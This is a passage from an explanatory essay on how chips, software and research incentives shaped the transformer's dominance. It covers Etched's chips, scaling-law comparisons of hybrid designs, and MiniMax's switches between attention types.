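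Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, estimated that a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Most machine-learning researchers can't afford that, so they work with the chips that exist. How well their ideas do then depends on what chip makers have built for other customers.

### The decades neural networks lost

Hooker's main example is the neural network, most of whose components existed early. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each parameter contributed to an error, dates from 1963 in her account, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, appeared in 1982, and researchers trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Yet the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

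She mainly blames the CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer. It carries out complicated instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a single channel. A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, which could all be done at the same time, but a CPU does them in sequence. Researchers saw the mismatch at the time, and a series of essays from the early 1980s argued that neural networks would need massive parallelism.

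Some engineers did build parallel machines. Most of those that reached users, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited the logic programs that dominated AI at the time. The Connection Machine's maker went bankrupt after its military funding ran out. Later chips for neural networks were promising, but each new version needed custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to cover the cost. Ordinary processors were also improving so fast that they would soon have overtaken a specialised chip.

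Video game players paid for the development of the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple operations at once because drawing a picture requires it. Training a neural network also requires many simple operations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to use GPUs for it. Hooker notes that a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

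Software held neural networks back too. Until the mid-1990s AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but are clumsy for neural networks. Most people who worked on networks wrote them in lower-level languages such as C++. Matlab, in 1992, and Torch, in 2002, were better tools.

Hooker's history shows a long delay that ended by accident, but it is harder to say how much of the delay came from the wrong kind of chip. Even a perfectly designed neural network chip in 1989 would have had a tiny fraction of the transistors of a 2012 GPU, and nobody yet had the millions of labelled photographs used to train the networks of 2012. Hooker partly acknowledges this when she says that one missing factor is enough to prevent a breakthrough.

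### Why an unusual operation runs slowly

By 2019 neural networks had the chips they needed, but researchers who wanted to try unusual networks faced a new version of the old problem. Two of these researchers, Barham and Isard, described research software as "stuck in a local basin of performance and programmability" in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). A local basin is a local optimum pictured as a low point instead of a peak.

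Capsule networks are an image-recognition design from 2017 in which small groups of units represent parts of an object, and a routing procedure decides which groups feed which. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.

Modern chips favour the standard design partly because they can multiply numbers much faster than they can load them. To multiply two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a chip loads 2 million numbers and does a billion multiplications, or 500 for each number loaded. If it only multiplies each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other, it loads the same 2 million numbers but does only a million multiplications, so it is left waiting for data. Attention and feed-forward layers consist mostly of the first operation, called dense matrix multiplication.

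The rest of the reason is software. Scheduling instructions well on a GPU or TPU is so difficult that engineers concentrate on a small set of kernels, which are ready-made routines for common operations. A researcher whose operation is not in that set has two options, and Barham and Isard tried both.

One way to run the capsule operation was to have a compiler write a new kernel automatically. In a test on an ordinary convolution, the compiler's kernel was still eight times slower than it should have been after an hour of searching. In another test, the search beat a hand-written kernel after about 17 minutes, but a whole model may need many kernels. The other way was to build the capsule operation from existing kernels. This method was the easiest and ran fastest, although the program copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

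Kernels also fix the order in which numbers are stored in memory. If one kernel needs a table stored row by row and the next needs it column by column, the software has to rearrange the table in between. Engineers choose these orders in advance to make each kernel fast by itself, so when a program combines kernels in a new way, much of its running time may go to rearranging data.

Barham and Isard wanted programmers to be able to refer to an array's dimensions by name instead of by position. They found that the people who could make this possible were waiting for each other, much as internet providers and application developers did over IPv6. Named dimensions are hard to try out while the low-level kernels require a fixed order, and developers have little reason to write flexible kernels while every programming language calls the fixed-order ones.

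Barham and Isard's evidence comes from a few kernels in one year, and tools have improved since. In 2021 OpenAI released Triton, a language that makes GPU kernels easier to write. Globes' *Nvidia rival Majestic Labs reports $600m orders for AI server* calls Triton the biggest rival to CUDA, the software programmers have long used to run code on Nvidia's chips. Majestic, an Israeli chip maker, designed its processors to work with Triton and with PyTorch, the most popular machine-learning library. A researcher with an unusual layer today would probably lose less speed than they did, but would still lose some.

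It is also unclear whether capsule networks were a good idea that slow kernels held back. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the capsule network of 2017 made about as many errors as ordinary convolutional networks did when researchers first tried them on the same set. Capsules may have been no better than convolutions, or they may have needed the years of tuning that convolutions received afterwards. Nobody can tell which without doing that tuning, just as nobody can settle whether Cowan's rival reactors were better without developing them further.

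### Matrix multiplication feeds itself

Chip makers have sensible reasons to reinforce the standard design. Hooker cites an estimate by Jeff Dean of Google that a chip pays for itself only if people will use it for its purpose for more than three years. Designers therefore optimise operations they are sure will last, and in 2020 matrix multiplication was the safest choice. Models that use it run fast, so more people build them, which makes it an even safer choice for the next chip. This is a case of Arthur's increasing returns, except that the gains from adoption come through kernels and circuits instead of experience.

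Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, engineers at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity on the blog of SIGARCH, the computer architects' professional group, add that the loop changes new ideas as well as blocking them. Someone with a new problem will recast it as a chain of matrix multiplications, because that gives immediate access to decades of optimised software. Nobody has shown that every part of intelligence can be recast this way without loss.

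The case for a single platform is that if everyone uses the same kind of chip, each improvement helps everyone and ideas compete under similar conditions. But those conditions favour ideas that consist of matrix multiplications, because the chips were designed for them.

How much poor hardware and software support holds back a rival design depends on the size of the problem. Suppose full attention needs N² steps for a text of N tokens and a rival needs N, but each of the rival's steps takes 100 times as long because nobody has tuned them. At 50 tokens the rival takes twice as long, but at 10,000 tokens it is 100 times faster. Poorly suited hardware slows a design by a roughly constant factor, while the saving from a better algorithm can grow without limit as the text gets longer. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg give a real case, a method for finding similar items in a database that by itself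 brought a speedup of around 30,000-fold, about as much as four decades of better chips. The growing saving may partly explain why layers that need less computation gained ground just as companies began to offer models that read very long texts.

Some writers think the chips had much more influence. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, the independent researcher Jaeho Seol (2026) argues that GPUs made the transformer "the path of least resistance", and that the field then mistook its convenience for a discovery about intelligence. His evidence that other structures work comes mainly from the brain, whose regions differ in their layers and cell types, and from convolutional networks, which learned to recognise images from less data than transformers later needed.

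Convolutional networks weaken his case. They were the first great success of GPUs and had highly tuned kernels, yet transformers overtook them on many image tasks. Hardware may explain why the transformer beat recurrent networks, but it can't explain this later success. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware also held back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. That example has weakened too, because in 2025 the American start-up Inception reported a text-diffusion model, built on a transformer, that wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second on a standard Nvidia GPU.

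### Chips that run only transformers

In June 2024 the Californian start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer built into its circuits rather than one only tuned for it. Sohu therefore could not run convolutional or recurrent networks. Etched acknowledged in the announcement, *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, that if another architecture replaced transformers, "our chips will be useless".

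Etched argued that GPUs use little of their silicon for arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 has about 270,000 circuits that multiply and add, and at some 10,000 transistors each they take up 2.7 billion of its 80 billion transistors, a little over 3%. Etched attributed most of the rest to programmability, which overstates the waste, since some of the rest is memory and connections that a transformer chip needs too. The company said that by dropping this flexibility it could fit more arithmetic circuits on a chip and keep them busy over 90% of the time, compared with about 30% on a GPU. It claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s, but no outsider had tested this.

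Etched based its business case on the hardware lottery, which it mentioned by name and welcomed. A custom chip costs $50 million to $100 million to develop, so a company that spends $10 billion a year on running models would recover the cost in a year from a 1% saving. Once such chips existed, Etched wrote, any replacement for the transformer would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu, its own chip.

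Specialised chips can raise the cost of switching to another design. Suppose, as an invented example, that a transformer workload costs 100 to run on GPUs and a rival design needs only a third as much computation. The rival would cost about 33 on GPUs, while the transformer would cost 10 on Etched's chip if that chip is ten times cheaper, as the company claims.

| | Transformer | Rival design |
|---|---|---|
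| GPUs only | 100 | 33 |
| With a transformer-only chip | 10 | 33, since it still needs GPUs |
| With an equally cheap chip for both | 10 | 3.3 |

The rival wins easily in the first row and loses badly in the second, although neither design has changed. To win in the second row, it would have to use less than a tenth of the computation that the standard design uses. Owners who had already paid for the chips would need an even larger saving, because they would compare the whole cost of the new system with only the electricity and upkeep of the old one. The chip was for inference, the running of finished models, so a laboratory could still have trained a rival on GPUs, but it would have had trouble selling the result cheaply.

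This has not happened so far, because Etched changed its plan. When Etched (2026) announced a working chip in June, it said that its systems were running Mamba, a state-space design, alongside the transformers DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and that it had designed them for "models of all shapes". Kleiner Perkins, one of its investors, writes that the original idea "expanded to inference more broadly" as the market evolved, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* lists Mamba among the designs the system runs well. Some press reports still describe Sohu as a chip for transformers alone, including Infobae's *Etched evalúa ofertas que la valúan hasta en 50.000 millones de dólares* (2026).

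Etched's own account of what its machines run is better evidence than a newspaper's summary, though the company has an interest in looking flexible and gave no speed for Mamba. If the account is right, the firm that stood to gain most from locking the industry in decided to support a rival design within two years. The spread of hybrid models over that period would have been reason enough for the decision. The change did not put off investors. Etched raised $700 million at a valuation of $21 billion in August (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*), and Infobae reports early talks at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion.

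Other chip makers specialise in one part of the model. The American company d-Matrix says it runs the feed-forward layers and their experts on its own Corsair chips and the rest of the model on GPU servers. The company reports a speed of 845 tokens a second for a single user, according to ServerNews' *Эскадрон ИИ-агентов шальных*. A buyer of such chips is tied to the feed-forward layers, the half of the transformer that has changed least. Since the hybrids all keep these layers, the buyer could replace attention and go on using the chips.

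### When the idea comes first

Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper, has said that early transformers fitted Google's own chips badly too. The design was good enough that engineers later built chips to suit it. This limits the claim that the transformer won because it suited the machines of its day, although it did suit GPUs much better than recurrent networks did.

Nvidia also twice took about five years to add special hardware for an idea that had already proved itself on less suitable chips. Researchers won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network on GPUs in 2012, and Nvidia added dedicated matrix-multiplication circuits to its data-centre chips in 2017. The transformer appeared in 2017, and Nvidia announced its first chip with special support for it in 2022.

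Kaiser's example is limited because the transformer consisted of matrix multiplications from the start, so Google had to adjust its chips but not the principle behind them. A design based on something else, such as circuits that stay silent until a signal arrives, as nerve cells mostly do, would need a different kind of chip before anyone could show that it works at scale.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a market to build for. Albert Gu and Tri Dao took the more common route and fitted Mamba to existing chips. The first version, in 2023, needed a custom kernel. For Mamba-2, in 2024, they reworked the mathematics so that most of the calculation became matrix multiplication, which made the central layer two to eight times faster than before. In exchange, they gave up some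 freedom in how the state could change from one token to the next. Nvidia's hybrid models use Mamba-2, so the design that has gone furthest in replacing attention did so after Gu and Dao had reshaped it for chips that suit attention.

### Where researchers and money go

Chips limit what researchers can run, but researchers also choose what to work on, and several prominent ones think too many have chosen language models. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years. He thought its success had ended open publication at the leading laboratories and drawn nearly everyone into language models. A month earlier Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to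 work on language models, because that work was in the hands of large companies.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said in an August 2025 lecture that AI had to some extent lost its way as it became a huge industry. That November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that the rush to build ever larger models had left the field with more companies than ideas.

All four know the field well, and were pursuing or promoting other approaches when they said these things or soon after. Their complaint also assumes that the supply of researchers and money is roughly fixed. Language models brought a lot of new money into AI, so work on other approaches could have grown while its share shrank.

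*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, sorted AI preprints by topic and tracked how varied the topics were. It found that variety had stopped growing in the years before the study, but had not declined. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and received more citations, and company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation. The study was published two years before ChatGPT was released.

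In the larger study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and compared scientists who used AI with those who did not. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, though this may partly reflect the kind of scientist who takes up AI early. As AI spread, the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by about 4.6%, and their engagement with each other's work fell by 22%. This is probably because AI works best on questions with plenty of data, which many people are often already studying.

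This study covers physicists, biologists and chemists who use AI as a tool, though it is often cited in arguments about AI research. The 4.6% shrinkage in their topics shows that a convenient method can draw researchers to the same topics. It is little evidence of whether designers of neural networks have stopped looking for alternatives to the transformer, which neither study measured.

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives a reason to accept some narrowing. He reviewed 70 years of AI, including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and found that researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems and kept losing to general methods that could use more computation. On this reading, deep learning crowded out its rivals on merit. But Sutton's general methods are search and learning, and he names no particular network. He has since said that language models depend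 heavily on human knowledge, in the form of text, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Hooker's argument also complicates the lesson, because which methods can use more computation depends partly on which chips companies make.

Companies pursuing rival approaches do raise money. Liquid AI, a company from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that builds models with few or no attention layers, raised $250 million in December 2024 in a round led by AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. LeCun left Meta and raised about $1 billion in March 2026 for AMI Labs, which aims to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. These sums are large for untested ideas but small compared with the leading companies' budgets. Etched estimated in 2024 that every large AI company would spend more than $100 billion over the following few years.

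Opponents of language models, such as Yann LeCun, don't necessarily oppose the transformer. His group at Meta built models that learned from video by predicting abstract representations of the missing parts, without generating any text, and the networks that made the predictions were transformers.

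## What it costs to test a rival design at full scale

A company considering replacing part of the transformer usually trains a small version of the new design first, because a small run is cheap. Upstage compared its designs at a twenty-fifth of their final size before it built Solar Open 2. But the design with the lowest error in a small test may not have the lowest error at the size the company will sell, because designs differ in their scaling slope, the rate at which error falls as training compute grows.

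### A rival that wins only when it is large

No model can predict every next word, so the training penalty never falls to zero. "Error" here means the part of the penalty above that floor. In experiments, error falls roughly as a power of C, the compute used in training. Suppose the standard design's error is C^−0.10 and a rival's is 1.3 × C^−0.12, so the rival's error starts 30% higher but falls faster as compute grows. The rival is invented, but the standard design's exponent is realistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of −0.093 for small modern transformers and cites an earlier study that found −0.092 to −0.106.

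C = 1 stands for one hour on one AI chip, which costs about $2. That price comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), in which the Chinese company MiniMax reports renting 512 Nvidia chips for three weeks for $534,700.

| Compute C | Cost of one run | Standard design's error | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 500,000 | $1 million | 0.27 | 0.27 |
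| 100 million | $200 million | 0.16 | 0.14 |

An engineer who spends $2,000 on each design gets an error of 0.57 for the rival and 0.50 for the standard design, and would normally drop the rival. The errors are equal when C^0.02 = 1.3, so C is 1.3^50, or about 500,000. A run of that size costs $1 million, and the rival only ties. Its error is 10% lower when a run costs about $200 million, and a standard run would have to be almost three times as large to match it. A company could go straight to a run of that size, but it would be risking $200 million on a design that had lost every test.

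Measuring the slope is cheaper. Runs at C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 cost about $2,200 in total for each design, and they would show the rival's error at 1.30, 1.24, 1.19 and 1.13 times the standard design's. The engineer could then project the value of C at which the two errors would be equal. But the projection is very sensitive to the rival's exponent. If the exponent were 0.13 instead of 0.12, the crossover would come at about 6,300. If it were 0.11, the crossover would come at about 250 billion, where a single run costs $500 billion. Careful measurement could distinguish these cases, since the rival's error at C = 1,000 would be 0.53 in the first and 0.61 in the second. The engineer would still have to assume that both designs follow the same power laws far beyond the largest test.

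Projections of this kind have misled researchers before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how a laboratory should divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. Later work found they had misjudged the exponents, partly because their models were small. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended increasing both in equal proportion. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes the OpenAI team tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 budgets OpenAI's rule needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

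A fair test also requires good settings for both designs at every size. Laboratories have spent years finding them for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly train a transformer with SGD, an older training method, except in small batches, but another team found settings that nearly closed SGD's gap with the usual method. As with capsule networks, a poor score may come from the design or from the settings, and finding out which takes many more runs.

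### What matched comparisons have found

In practice, the ranking of designs does change with size. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs at Google, including mixtures of experts, a form of linear attention, and MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. The best performer could differ from one size to the next. The study predates today's hybrids, and two later studies cover the designs relevant here in more detail.

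Gundlach and colleagues retested the LSTM against the transformer, which had displaced it. They trained both on web text, using models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap is about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets, and if the trend continued it would be several hundred-fold at 2023 budgets.

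Gundlach and colleagues also undid four of the main improvements since 2017, including rotary position encoding, and found that the old-style transformer had almost the same slope as the modern one. The improvements they tested reduced the compute needed for training by a roughly constant factor, less than ten in total, whereas switching from LSTM to transformer changed the slope. The larger figures are extrapolations from small models, and they found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

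The transformer, unlike the invented rival, was already ahead at the smallest sizes in this comparison, so cheap tests were enough to justify choosing it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some designs do worse at small scale but better at large scale. Engineers would have dropped such designs early, so we can't tell how many there were from the history of successful designs.

The most careful test of a present-day rival comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with linear-attention layers that use the delta rule. They trained both models on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to match the transformer's error on web text and 49% fewer to match its MMLU score. It was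 worse at code at the end of this stage, scoring 17.1 to the transformer's 19.6. After the next stage of training, it was slightly ahead on code, 32.9 to 32.1, and further ahead on a harder version of MMLU, 43.1 to 36.6.

The match is close but not exact. Merrill and colleagues changed some training settings, and the layers they replaced were sliding-window layers. The 7-billion-parameter comparison therefore shows linear layers beating windowed ones, but it does not test them against full attention in every layer.

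For a stricter comparison, they trained several designs at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of text at each size. They then fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the training penalty, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the floor. The exponents α and β are the slopes, and the constants A and B show how far each design starts from the floor.

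The slopes of the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. When Merrill and colleagues gave every design the same exponent, 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is so low, this small difference in B means the hybrid needs only (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22), or about 56%, as many tokens to make the last term of the formula equally small.

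This hybrid is therefore the reverse of the invented rival, with the same slope and a better start, and small tests were enough to show this. Another hybrid in the same experiments, which used Mamba-2 layers in the same proportion, gave less regular results. The scores below are average errors on maths, code and general questions, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Transformer | Mamba-2 hybrid | Delta-rule hybrid |
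|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.130 | 1.077 |
| 370 million | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.799 |
| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.717 |
| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.669 |

The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer at the six smaller sizes and lost at the largest. A laboratory that stopped at 760 million parameters would have ranked the hybrid above the transformer. This one reversal could be chance, particularly as models compared at the same nominal size differ somewhat in actual size. Nvidia also chose Mamba-2 for its much larger Nemotron models.

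The formula, fitted to models of up to 1 billion parameters, predicted the penalty of the two 7-billion models to within 0.3% and that of a 32-billion transformer to within 1.7%. These predictions are good, but the two 7-billion models differed by only about 1.4%, so the error at 32 billion was larger than the gap an engineer would be trying to detect.

Merrill and colleagues think the hybrid learns from fewer tokens because it can do more kinds of tasks, such as following a program as its variables change and then looking up a stored value. Their own language tests don't fit this explanation well, because linear layers without sign reversal scaled almost as well even though they should be less capable according to the theory.

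Further training on longer texts, like an increase in size, can reverse a ranking. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained hybrids of up to 1 billion parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Hybrids with sliding windows did better than hybrids with linear attention. After some further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the linear-attention hybrids were ahead. A company that chose after the first stage would have picked sliding windows, the design that did worse after the second.

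### What would persuade a transformer's inventor

Two co-authors of the 2017 transformer paper were to take opposite sides on the design's future at an event in San Francisco on 5 May 2026, according to Pathway's advance notice, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026). Łukasz Kaiser would defend the transformer against Llion Jones, now chief technology officer of Sakana AI; Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI; and Adrian Kosowski of Pathway. The winner would be chosen by volume of applause. Pathway sells a rival design, so neither the verdict nor the choice of speakers is strong evidence.

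According to a newsletter, Kaiser would concede to a design with a better scaling slope, and Jones thought the transformer might be a local optimum.

Kaiser's condition is fair to small companies, because it doesn't require them to beat the largest transformers. The invented rival would meet it at C = 1,000 even though its error would still be higher than the transformer's, provided that Kaiser accepted the measurement. The transformer meets it when compared with the LSTM. Olmo Hybrid doesn't, because its slope is the same as the transformer's, but a company that could save a third or more of its training tokens would want it anyway. The condition tests whether a design would eventually far outperform the transformer, and a company may have good reason to switch for a smaller improvement.

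It also covers only what the training penalty measures. Kaiser is an enthusiastic user of AI coding tools but is unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do, according to the summary of his interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*. If transformers lack something that barely helps with predicting text, a rival design could have it and still show no better slope.

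Jones's claim is harder to test. If he means that the transformer itself is a local optimum, the hybrids are evidence against him, because designers improved it by swapping one type of layer. But he may mean that the whole family of designs that use stacked blocks and train on the next token is a local optimum, including the hybrids. The matched comparisons can't settle this, since every design that did well in them belongs to that family. A design from outside it would probably need substantial funding before it outperformed existing ones, as Whittle's engine did.

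### MiniMax leaves full attention twice

MiniMax has tested rival designs at full scale more publicly than most companies, and has changed its mind in the process. *MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes MiniMax-Text-01, a model the company released in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion were active for each token. Most of its attention layers used "lightning attention", the company's fast version of linear attention.

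M1, a reasoning model built on it, followed in June. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so attention that takes less compute should help them more than most models. *MiniMax-M1* puts M1's computation at 25% of R1's, DeepSeek's reasoning model, when each writes 100,000 tokens. Like Ant Group's figure for Ling 2.5, this compares two whole models.

In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which used full attention in every layer and was much smaller than MiniMax-01. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active. People kept asking the company why it had gone back to full attention, and Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining and had worked on MiniMax-01, wrote a reply.

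Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids had matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. At larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires chaining several facts together, such as working out who governs the city where an author was born. MiniMax devised a proxy measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether the proxy would still track real performance at an even larger scale, or what other weaknesses might be hidden, because the company had not run those experiments. He gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the deficit was.

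Sun thought evaluation was the real bottleneck. Harder tasks take far more compute to distinguish a difference between two models from chance. A tester needs about 5,000 problems to separate a model that solves 52% of them from one that solves 50% by two standard errors. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens, comparing the models on one skill takes 500 million tokens per model. MiniMax also kept changing its training data, and Sun warned that an experiment run on last month's mixture might give the opposite result on today's.

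Sun also complained about the software, though he thought all of its problems were solvable. He wrote that linear attention should need less computation than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but in practice many linear layers leave the chip waiting for memory, as Barham and Isard's unusual kernels did. They also lose more accuracy than full attention when the chip stores numbers at low precision, and M1 had serious precision problems in its last stage of training. Engineers still had to make linear layers work with tricks that full attention already used, such as reusing the stored part of a conversation for the next reply.

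MiniMax moved away from full attention again with M3 in 2026, this time to sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each token, a small index scores the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16 blocks, always including the most recent one. Ordinary attention then runs on only those 2,048 tokens. The model still stores every key and value, so it keeps the exact recall that linear layers lack.

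Each block is either chosen or not, so the usual training signal can't improve the index. MiniMax instead trained the index to give high scores to the tokens that the main attention scores highly.

The saving depends on the length of the text. With the dimensions that MiniMax tested, full attention does about 16,400 operations per earlier token. The index does about 512 per earlier token if its vectors are as long as those of the main attention, and the chosen blocks add a fixed 67 million operations in total.

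| Length of text in tokens | Full attention, operations per new token | Sparse attention | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 67 million | 69 million | none |
| 131,072 | 2.1 billion | 134 million | 16-fold |
| 1,048,576 | 17.2 billion | 604 million | 28-fold |

The last row agrees with the 28.4-fold saving that Lai and colleagues report. The saving cannot exceed 32-fold, because the index still processes every earlier token. For the same reason, the total computation for M3's attention still grows with the square of the length, though it is much smaller.

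MiniMax tested the design on models of 109 billion parameters, with 6 billion active, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. The full-attention model scored 67.0 on MMLU, and the model trained with sparse attention from the start scored 67.2. In the same order, the scores were 67.7 and 66.6 on BBH, 76.2 and 77.7 on school mathematics problems, and 75.0 and 77.5 on a test of retrieval from 32,000 tokens. The two training curves were almost identical.

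The chip time for these runs was not expensive. Each run took about 10^23 operations, by the rule of thumb that Merrill and colleagues apply of six operations per active parameter per token. A chip that sustains a third of its peak speed would need about 100,000 hours to do this. At the hourly rate MiniMax paid for M1, those hours would cost about $200,000, less than half of what it spent on the last stage of training that model. Many companies can afford to compare two designs at this scale. Doing so at the size of the largest models costs far more, as does repeating the test for every promising idea.

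MiniMax also had to write new kernels. Its routine for picking the best blocks ran five times as fast as the usual library routine. The company rearranged the calculation so that the chip did about 85 operations per byte loaded instead of 16. After this work, the 28-fold reduction in operations made the model 14.2 times faster at reading a million tokens and 7.6 times faster at writing.

There are reasons for caution about the scores. According to Sun, benchmarks including MMLU and BBH had failed to reveal the earlier hybrid's weakness. On agent tasks, Lai and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of the tasks, not how often it completed them. They also say that a gap remains in retrieval from long texts.

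MiniMax was not locked in to full attention. It used three designs in about a year and a half, and it needed nobody else's agreement to change, because customers can send text to a model without knowing how its attention works. Path dependence still affected its choices. The multi-hop deficit is a weakness of the rival design itself, but the software for rival designs was immature because engineers had spent years on full attention and much less time on the alternatives. Weak evaluation also favours the established design, since a company that can't rule out hidden flaws will prefer the design whose flaws it knows. Without Sun's figures, nobody outside MiniMax can say how much each reason mattered.

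MiniMax then moved to sparse attention, a close neighbour of full attention, partly because Lai and colleagues wanted to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *HydraHead* that several other teams found mixtures of linear and full attention hard to train and settled on full or sparse attention. But Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia kept linear or Mamba-2 layers in their large models, so the difficulty is not universal. It may depend on the type of layer, as it did in the Olmo experiments.

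Sun had expected full attention's advantage to be temporary. He wrote that computing power was growing more slowly while texts kept getting longer, so the benefits of attention methods that need less computation would gradually emerge. About eight months passed between M2 and the paper on its replacement.

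## What new models inherit from old ones

A company that trains a new model, as MiniMax did several times, usually already has an older one. The old model can shape the new one in several ways, some of which carry its design forward while others pass on only what it learned.

### Five routes from one model to the next

Engineers usually call a model's parameters its weights.

| Route | What the new model receives | Does the old design come with it? |
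|---|---|---|
| Continued training | All the old weights | Yes, unless engineers replace some layers first |
| Reused weights | Only the weights that fit | Partly, because the reused parts must keep their dimensions |
| Distillation | The old model's outputs, as examples to imitate | No |
| Shared data | Text that an older model wrote or selected | No |
| Shared tokenizer | The list of tokens | Only the list itself |

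In distillation, a model (the student) learns from the probabilities another model (the teacher) gives to possible next tokens, as well as from the token that came next in the text. If the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 60% and "wolf" 30%, the student learns that "wolf" would also have been reasonable. The student can have any design, since it needs only the teacher's outputs. In a simpler version, the teacher writes the training text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes specialist models for six fields, including mathematics and programming, which wrote the training data for the final model. That model did almost as well as the specialists, and further training closed the gap.

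Older models also supply ordinary training data. Six in ten tokens in Upstage's training mixture for Solar Open 2 were synthetic, meaning software had generated them. The Chinese company Zhipu AI uses a filter, trained partly on labels from a language model, to choose which web pages its models learn from. Such data can pass on knowledge, and probably mistakes, but it doesn't determine how the new model computes.

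Upstage kept its old tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because tokenizers from global models need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text. Keeping it also let Upstage reuse the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back, whose 1.61 billion weights would have been useless with a new vocabulary.

### What Solar Open 2 kept

Upstage copied 5.69 billion of Solar Open 2's 250 billion weights (2.3%) from Solar Open 1 and initialized the rest randomly. It reused the old weights for the token layers, the 12 full-attention layers and parts of the 36 linear-attention layers. The linear layers could not reuse the old keys and values because they use 64 separate sets, while the old model had 8. Nearly all the randomly initialized weights, about 242 billion, belong to the new model's 320 experts, which could not be matched one to one with the old model's 128.

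In a trial with 200 billion parameters, the model with inherited weights reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while one that started with entirely random weights needed 21.5 billion. The difference of 8.9 billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the roughly 12 trillion used to pretrain Solar Open 2. The inherited weights became more useful during the trial, but it covered only about the first 0.2% of a full run, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain at the end.

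Upstage kept the old model's 48 layers and its vectors of 4,096 numbers to make the transfer possible, although the new model has two and a half times as many weights. Other dimensions might have suited the larger model better, but the wish to reuse 2.3% of its weights was a reason not to choose them.

### MiniMax's failed conversion

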